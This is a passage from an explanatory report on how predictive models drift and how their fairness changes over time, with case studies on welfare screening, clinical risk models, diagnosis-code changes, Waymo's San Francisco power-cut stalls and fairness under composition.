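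The finding about bias may be less certain than it looks, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 8% of such pilots. The city also relied on its investigators to decide which flags were wrong, and admitted that these judgments were open to interpretation.

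If the reversal was real, its cause is still unclear. The training data differed greatly from ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the old process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. This difference helps explain why the model flagged too many people, which the city could have fixed by raising the cut-off. It does not explain why the errors moved from one group to another.

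The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. If a correction removes a four-point gap in development, but the uncorrected model would have had only a one-point gap among live applicants, the corrected model will have a three-point gap in the opposite direction. The age correction in intensive care may have failed in a similar way. Overcorrection does not directly explain the reversal between men and women, though, because the city had corrected only for nationality.

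Reweighting can also shrink a gap by making predictions worse for one group, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) showed with 3,000 simulated datasets in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. The standard method weights each person by how common their combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the outcome, compared with 10% of everyone else. Minority members with the outcome were 2.7% of the data but would have been about 2.1% if group and outcome were unrelated, so each received a weight of about 0.8, and the model learned to predict lower risks for the minority.

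The gap in missed cases shrank, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights depend on group sizes and base rates, so a correction that suits one city may not suit another.

Amsterdam's welfare system was still biased after the city stopped using Smart Check. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

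### When a gap does not mean the model is at fault

Unequal performance can come from differences between groups rather than from a bad model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually do better for some groups than others if the groups' circumstances differ. In the first section's hospital example, a change in the mix of patients cut sensitivity even though the risk estimates were still right. Doctors could have restored it only by following up many more healthy people.

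A causal analysis starts with how the groups differ and works out which gaps to expect. The table applies to the best possible model that does not use a person's group as an input.

| How the groups differ | Equal calibration? | Equal sensitivity and false positive rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of cases, but the same risk for each kind | Yes | Not in general |
| Different risk for people who look the same to the model | Not in general | Not in general |
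| Outcome more common in one group, but cases look the same | Not in general | Yes |
| Outcome equally common, but cases look different | Not in general | Not in general |

If the model does use the person's group, the best version is well calibrated for every group in all four situations, but its sensitivity and false positive rate will generally differ between groups. An auditor who requires equal sensitivity may therefore reject the most accurate model available. Poor calibration for one group is better evidence of a fault, because it means the model could make better use of the information about that group.

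Auditors can also weight the test data to make the groups more alike. In the scan example, they could give more weight to group B's typical cases until the two groups had the same mix. Sensitivity would then be 82% for both, so the mix of cases accounts for the whole gap. If a gap remained, they would look for another cause, such as poorer images or a missing input.

Even with this explanation, the model still misses 34% of cases in group B, but the explanation does suggest remedies. The developers could train the model on more atypical cases, or the hospital could give patients with unusual signs a second test. Lowering the cut-off for everyone in group B would also find more cases, but it would produce more false alarms.

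Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. Group B's cases might be atypical because its members have less access to doctors and get their scans later. Pfohl and colleagues also limit their argument to uses in which accurate predictions for every group serve fairness. That assumption is easier to accept for a scan that leads to treatment than for a welfare investigation, where a wrong flag is a burden. Amsterdam chose to spread that burden evenly, a value judgment it could not have derived from a causal diagram.

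Both ordinary group comparisons and causal tests can fail when the data leave people out. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression in the United States, where mothers from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated, so their recorded rate may be lower than the true rate. A model trained on those records would underestimate their risk and still look accurate when tested on the same records, because undiagnosed mothers would be counted as healthy. Reweighting would raise these mothers' predicted risk and might correct part of the error. If their recorded rate were accurate and higher than other mothers', the same method would lower their predicted risk and cause the model to miss more cases.

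## Does fairness drift over time, and does retraining restore it?

Ding and colleagues found that fairness hardly changed over four years of census data, but slower drift could take longer to appear. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed three medical models for ten years, using records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients in US veterans' hospitals. The models, trained on data from 2013, predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers checked the predictions for every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men. The models ran on past records, so they did not affect anyone's care.

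Some gaps existed from the start. In the 2013 test data, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Women had fewer complications, and the models raised fewer false alarms about them, which increases accuracy. But the models' sensitivity was 14 points lower for women on readmission and 18 points lower on pneumonia. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between Black and White patients, and the researchers found no clear difference in calibration by race or sex.

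### What recalibration did to the gaps

Davis and colleagues compared the original models with versions that they updated whenever a drift detector found that calibration was getting worse across all patients. They used a statistical test to choose the mildest change that would help. The options were to leave the model alone, shift every risk estimate up or down, combine a shift with stretching or compressing the estimates, or fit a more flexible curve. These changes are forms of recalibration, which converts a model's old estimates into new ones, whereas retraining fits the model itself again.

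The mortality model needed two recalibrations (in 2014 and 2018). The pneumonia model needed four (one in 2014, one in 2016 and two in 2020). The readmission model needed six (two in 2014, one in 2017, one in 2018 and two in 2020). The table shows what happened to the main gaps.

| Gap | Original model | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
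| Accuracy by sex, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, but wider than in the original model in later years |
| Calibration by race, all three | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |

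The models started out more accurate for women, so the wider gaps by sex mean that accuracy fell faster for men. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration made the model more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

The pneumonia model's calibration gap by sex narrowed because calibration got worse for men while staying steady for women. Recalibration helped men more than women, which kept the gap from closing. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, although the updated one was better calibrated for both sexes.

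Recalibration can also restore one measure while worsening another. The readmission model regained its accuracy, but its sensitivity fell below its 2013 level, probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model calibrated to the old rate flags too many patients, which catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Recalibration lowers the model's risk estimates, so it causes fewer false alarms but misses more true cases.

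### Why one correction does not suit everyone

Recalibration's effect on fairness depends on whether the model's estimates have gone wrong in the same way for each group. Suppose men's true risk is 8% and women's is 5%, but the model now estimates 10% for men and 6.25% for women. Both estimates are a quarter too high, so multiplying every estimate by 0.8 corrects both.

Now suppose that only the men's estimate has drifted, and the model's 5% estimate for women is still correct. Among 100 patients, the model predicts 9.55 complications, but 7.73 occur. To get the total right, the hospital multiplies every estimate by 0.81. The men's estimate becomes 8.1%, which is nearly right, but the women's drops to 4%. The correction improves overall calibration but introduces an error for women.

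Shifting or stretching the estimates also leaves patients in the same order of risk. If a model has become worse at distinguishing Black patients who will develop pneumonia from those who won't, this kind of recalibration can't fix that. This limit may partly explain why the gap by race persisted, though Davis and colleagues did not test for a cause.

The study was exploratory, and its results for women are especially uncertain because the data included only 158,677 operations on women, compared with 1,580,989 on men. That is about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, about 37 of these women would have died each quarter, but women's death rate was lower than men's, leaving even fewer deaths from which to estimate sensitivity. The comparisons by race covered only Black and White patients because other groups were too small.

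The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests they ran, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (P < 0.01). Three outcomes, two comparisons and about ten measures gave roughly 60 gaps in the original models that could have shown a trend. If none had really changed, we would expect fewer than one to pass that threshold by chance. Repeated testing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the wider accuracy gaps by sex, which appeared in all three models. The claims about individual updates are weaker. For example, the researchers credit recalibration with reducing the pneumonia model's accuracy gap by sex, but their test found no such effect.

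### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

Recalibration leaves most of an old model in place. To see what happens when developers retrain the model itself, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The task was to predict weeks with more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies:

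- **No retraining:** keep the model trained on the first batch.
- **Latest batch:** train a new model on only the most recent batch.
- **Random sample:** train on a sample from all past batches, about as large as one batch.
- **All past data:** train on everything collected so far.

They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

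To measure stability, they trained copies of a model on resampled versions of the same data and checked how often the copies agreed about the same person. This self-consistency runs from 0.5, where the copies split evenly, to 1, where they always agree, and lower values mean more arbitrariness. They also compared self-consistency between groups and counted how often a prediction flipped from one retraining to the next. Unlike the negative flips discussed earlier, these flips include changes from wrong to right.

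| | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Sensitivity gap by sex | 21 points | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Sensitivity gap by age | 16 points | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Sensitivity gap by caregiver's education | 25 points | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Sensitivity gap by family income | 19 points | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Arbitrariness | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.07–0.08 |

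Bilionis and colleagues found that, compared with using all past data, training only on the latest batch made predictions more arbitrary and widened the sensitivity gaps by age, education and income. They conclude that it consistently increased disparities, but it produced the smallest gap by sex. Compared with leaving the model alone, it was no worse on three of the four gaps and only one point worse on the fourth. The results support keeping older data more clearly than they support avoiding updates.

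Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. The researchers called a person's predictions unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 5.2% of female patients and 4.2% of male ones. These differences are small for a study of this size. If half the patients were female, the difference between the sexes would be two or three people.

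The fairness gaps may also be partly noise. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain why small samples make gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 50% in each of two groups. In a sample, the measured sensitivities will usually differ by chance, and if an auditor records only the size of the gap, not which group did better, these chance differences won't cancel out. With 25 true cases from one group and 100 from the other, the average recorded gap is 9 points. With 500 and 2,000 cases, it is 2 points. The batches in the diabetes study averaged about 17 to 30 people, each observed for several weeks, so differences of two or three points between strategies are weak evidence. The models also predicted poorly, with AUCs of at most 0.65.

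### Few recent cases

Developers often retrain on recent data because old data may no longer describe current patients. But this leaves a smaller sample, which can hurt small groups most. Suppose a hospital retrains on last year's 10,000 patients. If 4% belong to a minority and 5% of each group had a complication, the model can learn from only 20 minority patients with complications. Five years of similar data would give it 100.

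The choice of data matters as well as the amount. In the diabetes study, the random sample from every batch gave better predictions than the latest batch, although the two were about the same size. One likely reason is that weeks from the same patient resemble one another, and the random sample covered more patients, and so more kinds of patient.

A much larger study of suicide risk also found that models performed worse when trained only on the newest data. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, trained models on records from a group of Boston hospitals. When tested on patients from the same year as the newest training data, models trained on that year alone had an average AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.800 for those trained on all years up to then. The single-year models' performance also declined faster. After eight years they had lost more than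 17% of a new model's advantage over chance, compared with 12.1% for the models trained on all years.

Xiong and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of information. Their method starts from the current year's model and adjusts it to do well under the worst of several plausible futures, which it builds from mixtures of past and present models. It raised the average AUC to 0.815 and cut the eight-year loss to 7.65%. They did not measure fairness, so it is unclear whether every group would benefit.

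### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

Retraining can change an individual's prediction even if nothing about the patients has changed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained several kinds of model 100 times each on different samples of 500 simulated patients. Every kind averaged between 72% and 74% accuracy. But for a patient with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the middle 95% of risk estimates across training runs spanned 26 percentage points with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and 49 points with a larger neural network.

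Training on 5,000 patients reduced these ranges to 8 and 15 points. Some variation came from chance in training. When Miller and Blume trained the larger network repeatedly on the same 500 patients, changing only the random seed, the estimates still spanned about 14 points.

A wide range of risk estimates matters most for people near the cut-off for treatment, since for others it may not change the decision. In data on heart attack patients, the neural network's estimates varied most for people at high risk of death, well above the 7% cut-off, so many of them would have been classed as high-risk whichever version the hospital used.

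This arbitrariness is a fairness problem if it affects one group more than others. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to choose, from several equally accurate models, the one that is most stable or accurate for a small group. More data from that group can help, and so can comparing how several retrained versions perform on each group before choosing one.

### When the average improves and a group loses out

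Training usually minimizes a model's average error over everyone, so an update can help most people and harm a few. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found an example in 78,475 visits to an American emergency department. They trained models to predict, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. One update retrained the old model on more data. Another also added laboratory results, which were available for 83% of visits by the three-hour mark. Each model flagged the fifth of visits with the highest estimated risk of admission.

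| Share of admitted patients flagged | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory results added | The same, with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Black patients without laboratory results | 14.2% | 3.9% | 11.7% |

Doctors tend to order tests for patients who seem ill, so the model learned that an untested patient was probably at lower risk. This was true on average, and the untested patients' risk estimates became better calibrated. But the estimates for many tested patients rose above theirs, and because the list had a fixed length, some untested patients lost their places. For each admitted patient without tests who dropped off the list, about three admitted patients with tests joined it. The researchers found nearly the same pattern in 100,000 visits to a second hospital, where the model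 flagged 22.6% of untested admitted patients after ordinary retraining and 4.9% with laboratory results.

The update may still be the better choice if each correct alert is equally useful. But doctors are already investigating the patients they test, so an alert might help an untested patient more. The study did not measure whether alerts changed anyone's treatment.

Siddappa and colleagues recovered most of the loss without changing the model by using separate cut-offs to give untested patients the same share of the list as under ordinary retraining. Overall accuracy fell very little, but Black patients without tests remained worse off than under ordinary retraining, because the cut-offs did not control how places on the list were divided among untested patients.

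### How common is drift?

Studies that look for drift tend to find it, but often in only part of the population. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) tested 242 health outcomes in different years from 2015 to 2020, for a total of 1,010 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current-year patients. They counted a shift only if the newer model was clearly better.

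By this standard, 9.7% of the tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, while 93.0% had shifted for at least some sub-population. The researchers used an algorithm to search for patients for whom the older model did worse. These patients need not share a race, sex or age, so the second figure does not mean that 93% of models become unfair. The algorithm could also use the outcome to define a group, such as people in their late forties who turned out to have cancer, which a hospital could not identify in advance. Still, the figure shows that a stable average is poor evidence that a model has stayed equally good for everyone.

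Models in live use can also stay stable for years. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted readmission. Its average calibration showed no significant trend for two and a half years from January 2018, but may have begun to change in the last year of the study, which ended in March 2022.

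The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 this number jumped to 136, because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader population. Among the original kinds of patient it was 22, so the model had hardly drifted within its original operating domain. The study measured overall performance, so it can't show whether fairness was equally stable.

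The surgical study is still the best direct evidence on fairness over a long period. In it, some gaps widened, some narrowed and others held steady for a decade. The study covered three models from one health system, which is too few to estimate how often each pattern occurs elsewhere.

Estimating this will be difficult even with more models, because audits often cannot show whether an update has changed a gap. In one set of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, each audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. With a common statistical method, 1,919 of 2,000 audits were inconclusive about whether updating had changed the sensitivity gap by more than half a point. Another method gave more correct answers (376 instead of 78) but also more wrong ones (43 instead of 3). In 13 cases, the second method wrongly indicated that updating had reduced the gap.

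Whether updating a model narrows or widens a fairness gap can depend on the population being measured. Ceross and Zhu used census data from 29 states to compare a regularly updated model with one that was never changed. When they counted each survey record equally, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. Updating also raised the false positive rate for Black people in both cases, by 0.56 and 1.06 points respectively, so they faced more false positives even when the gap shrank.

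## How can changes in connected systems cause harm?

A system can also become less safe or less fair because something it relies on has changed, even if nobody has updated it and it serves the same people in the same place. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

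### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At some of them, the car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer. Workers usually answer promptly, but that evening requests arrived faster than the workers could handle them.

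Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities commission. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
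| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

A queue can quickly go from harmless to serious. Suppose ten remote workers take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. The real numbers are unknown. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

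Staffing for ordinary days is enough if cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a badly parked truck. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, much as one unexpected value shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was now adjusting them to its current scale. So the fleet's gradual growth had created a problem that became apparent when the traffic lights suddenly failed.

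Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a stop.

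Even a small share of failures can do a lot of harm in an emergency. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport. The city admits that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, which increased emergency calls by about 40%. But records describe the cars directly obstructing an ambulance and fire engines.

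Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. The hotline was supposed to limit the harm from a stuck car, but the same event that stranded the cars also filled the phone queue. There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, when five calls lasting 38 minutes got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

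Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's timeline largely supports him, since the company says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals for the first few hours. Suspending rides earlier would have left fewer cars on the road at 5 p.m., although the reports after 5:55 show that a suspension doesn't clear the streets at once.

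The cars' design also contributed, because it had them wait for an answer in a traffic lane. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the right label. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival would waste time in that case, because a car can't use its permission to go until the one in front has moved.

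Later official decisions dealt with procedures and did not determine the cause. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area in August, after staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit operator had protested, citing the power cut. Staff ruled the protest out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the cars' safety on the road.

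Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but means fewer human checks. Those checks can be wrong, as the remote worker's answer about an Austin school bus was, so the net effect on safety depends on how many mistakes they used to catch.

### New diagnosis codes

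A change in hospital records can be much harder to notice than the lights going out in San Francisco. Hospitals and insurers describe illnesses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and many medical models use these codes as inputs. In October 2015, the United States moved from the ninth version, with about 13,000 codes, to the tenth, with about 68,000. A model could therefore receive different inputs for a patient whose health had not changed.

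Translating the new codes back into the old ones only partly solves this. Suppose an old code covers 100 patients, 20 of whom go on to have a stroke, so a model learns to give anyone with the code a 20% risk. The new codes split them into 60 mild cases, with six strokes, and 40 severe cases, with 14. If the translation table links only the mild code to the old one, the model gives the mild cases twice their true risk of 10%. It receives no code for the severe cases' diagnosis, although 35% of them will have a stroke.

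Real translations between diagnosis codes have similar problems. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) cite an analysis in which 27% of the old codes had convoluted translations and 3% had none. They used insurance claims from a database of almost 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They translated every old code and kept only its broad category, but some categories still became about twice as common after the switch to the new codes.

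Lee and colleagues trained a model on patients up to the end of 2013 and tested it month by month. Its AUC fell gradually at first, then rapidly from October to December 2015. The timing suggests that the new codes were responsible for the rapid fall, but they may have affected the test as well as the model. If hospitals began to record heart failure or stroke differently, some of the decline would come from changes in the outcomes used to grade the predictions. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between men and women, so the study is evidence of lower accuracy but not of a new fairness gap.

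The damage was hard to repair with old data. Lee and colleagues trained five models on records from before the switch, then tested them on patients from 2016 onwards. The models were right 53–54% of the time about whether a patient would develop heart failure within about a year, while guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers then gave more weight to the old patients whose codes best resembled those in the first three months of new records, which raised one neural network's accuracy from 53.0% to 53.2%. The low scores are only partly due to the codes, because predicting heart failure that far ahead is difficult anyway.

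Deaths in hospital are a cleaner test because the choice of codes doesn't change whether a patient died. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained a separate model on each year and tested it on all 12 years. The models generally did better on years from the same side of the switch in codes as their training year.

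The share of patients who died stayed stable, so there was no label shift. But the mix of codes changed, and so did the link between some codes and death. The change showed even though the researchers had merged both versions into the same broad chapters. Some common procedure categories shrank while others, such as imaging, grew, probably because the new system put the same work under a different heading.

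Fernández-Narro and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the 12 years into two groups, once by how similar the patient data were and once by how the models performed. When performance was measured by sensitivity, the two groupings differed only on 2014, and the researchers calculated a 2% probability that so close a match would occur by chance. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the years as unrelated. Medicine changes gradually, so any two records of it are likely to split into an early and a late group. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year, to protect patients' privacy. Lee and colleagues' monthly results are better evidence on timing, and the Boston results are better evidence that the problem lies in the inputs.

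### New record software

The same Boston hospital changed the software in its intensive-care units in 2008. The old and new programs stored the same measurement, such as heart rate, under different item numbers. A model trained on the old numbers could therefore treat a patient's recorded heart rate as missing.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. After the hospital's record system changed, the AUC of one type of model fell by 0.29 for predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting a long stay. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the first fall covers more than half that range. When they grouped the raw items into clinical concepts, so that differently named heart-rate entries all counted as heart rate, the falls shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. Most of the loss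 therefore seems to have come from changes in how the data were named, not from changes in patients or their care.

Grouping worked less well for the diagnosis codes. Merging two item numbers for heart rate loses nothing because they mean the same thing, but an old diagnosis code and its nearest new equivalent may cover different patients, and merging them removes that difference from the model's input.

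In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Otles and colleagues (2021) distinguished "temporal shift" (causes that lie in changes to patients and clinical work) from "infrastructure shift" (causes that lie in changes to how a model's data are accessed, extracted and processed). Their model predicted which patients would catch an infection in hospital. They tested it on 2019–20 records from a research database, then ran it live on 26,864 hospital stays in 2020–21.

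To tell the causes apart, the researchers also ran the model on research-database records from the live year. Comparing the two years within that database shows the temporal shift. Comparing the database with the live feed for the same year shows the infrastructure shift, because the patients are the same and only the data's route differs. A research database may contain a test result that staff entered a day late, which the live model could not have used.

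The model's AUC fell only from 0.778 to 0.767, well within the margin of error. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), rose from 0.163 to 0.189, a clearer decline because lower scores are better. Otles and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to infrastructure shift, even though the year of live use fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the gap arguably came from a fault in the original test, which assumed a live data supply that the model never had.

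### Fairness under composition

Changes in connected systems can also make a fair process unfair. As the first section's example of two screening stages showed, steps that are fair separately can be unfair together. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied such combinations in *Fairness Under Composition*. Suppose an employer's two screening steps each pass 80% of group A and 80% of group B. The same people in group A pass both steps, while in group B, passing one step is unrelated to passing the other.

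| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first step | 80% | 80% |
| Pass the second step | 80% | 80% |
| Pass both steps | 80% | 64% |

The general formula is

P(pass both) = P(pass first) × P(pass second) + C,

where C is the covariance, a measure of how much more often the two steps agree than they would by chance. In both groups the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. C is 0.16 in group A and zero in group B, so the whole 16-point gap comes from how the steps overlap. Testing each step alone cannot reveal C. With five steps of this kind, 80% of group A would still get through, but only 33% of group B.

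A gap between groups can appear even when neither step's pass rate has changed. Suppose the employer runs the first step and an outside firm runs the second. At first the firm's check passes the same people as the employer's test, so 80% of each group get through both. Then the firm buys data from a new supplier. It still passes 80% of each group, but in group B its results are now unrelated to the employer's. The share of group B getting through both steps falls to 64%, even though each company can truthfully report that its own step treats the groups equally.

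Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system. For example, if one step passes everyone in group A and 80% of group B, and a second passes 80% of group A and everyone in group B, then 80% of each group gets through. If the first step's owner then changes it to pass everyone, all of group B gets through but still only 80% of group A. An employer can avoid both mistakes by measuring who gets through the whole process, but only if the outside firm shares its results for each applicant.

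A change in one system can make another's results unfair even when the two belong to separate processes. One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples is online advertising, where advertisers bid to show an advert to a particular person. Suppose an employer bids $1 for every user, and at first nobody outbids it. Then a shop selling baby clothes starts bidding $2 for 60% of the women and 10% of the men. The job advert now reaches 90% of the men and 40% of the women, although the employer still bids the same amount for everyone and the shop has an ordinary commercial reason for its bids.

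One of the paper's solutions is for the platform to choose at random which advertiser may use each slot, before considering who the user is. If the employer gets half the slots, its advert reaches half of the men and half of the women. But the platform must not give the employer the slots the shop doesn't want, because most of them would be for men, and the gap would return. The platform would earn less this way, since slots would no longer go to the highest bidder. The employer can't make the change itself, and may not know that a competitor has arrived.

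### Undeclared dependencies

Often the owner of the changed part doesn't know who relies on it. Sculley and colleagues, the Google engineers who described entanglement, also warned about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. This can happen whenever a team writes results to a shared file or log, because other teams may start reading it without telling the team that produces it.

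Suppose a hospital laboratory changes the units in which it reports creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A healthy result of 1 milligram per decilitre becomes 88 micromoles per litre. The doctors know about the change and read the new numbers correctly. But a risk model that uses the same data still processes the 88 as milligrams per decilitre, so it classifies healthy patients as having kidney failure. The laboratory met its own standards and may not have known that the model existed.

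Requiring people to register before they can read the feed would give the laboratory a list of people to warn. The list would be incomplete if registered users passed the data on to others, and some systems, such as traffic lights, are used by people who never register.

Another safeguard is an interface contract, an agreement about what one system supplies to another. It can specify the units, the permitted range, how quickly data must arrive and what each side does if the other fails. Software can check much of this automatically, and a check that creatinine lies between 0.1 and 30 would have stopped most of the converted results. It is harder to check whether the data still mean the same thing. If the laboratory adopted a test that reads 10% higher, nearly every result would still fall within the range. The new diagnosis codes were also valid entries, even where they covered different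 patients.

A contract can also set limits on people's work. Waymo could have specified how many requests a minute its remote workers could answer, and what cars should do when requests exceeded that number. That would have given someone a reason to revisit the limit as the fleet grew. But, like Leveson's leading indicators, a contract covers only what people have thought of.

Change notices are useful when recipients have time and know what to test. The American government announced the new diagnosis codes years in advance, yet models trained on the old ones still got worse. A notice doesn't show how a change will affect a particular model, but a hospital could find out by coding a sample of records both ways and comparing the model's predictions. The owner of a data feed can help by temporarily running the old version alongside the new one, although Sculley and colleagues point out that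 old copies become outdated and that maintaining several versions costs money.

Harm can occur when companies aren't told about a change or don't act on the notice they receive. During a power cut, San Francisco sent self-driving car companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to keep their cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:43 a dispatcher was phoning about a Waymo car that blocked the avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must direct their cars out of such an area within two minutes and answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. These deadlines make it easy to tell whether a company has responded in time, but companies still need enough staff to meet them when many calls come in at once.

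The people around an affected system also need information about it. The DMV had learned of immobilised cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time. This requirement excludes most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The city has asked for the location and duration of every stop to help it plan for an earthquake, but Waymo treats those details as confidential.

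## How does a system change the conditions it was tested under?

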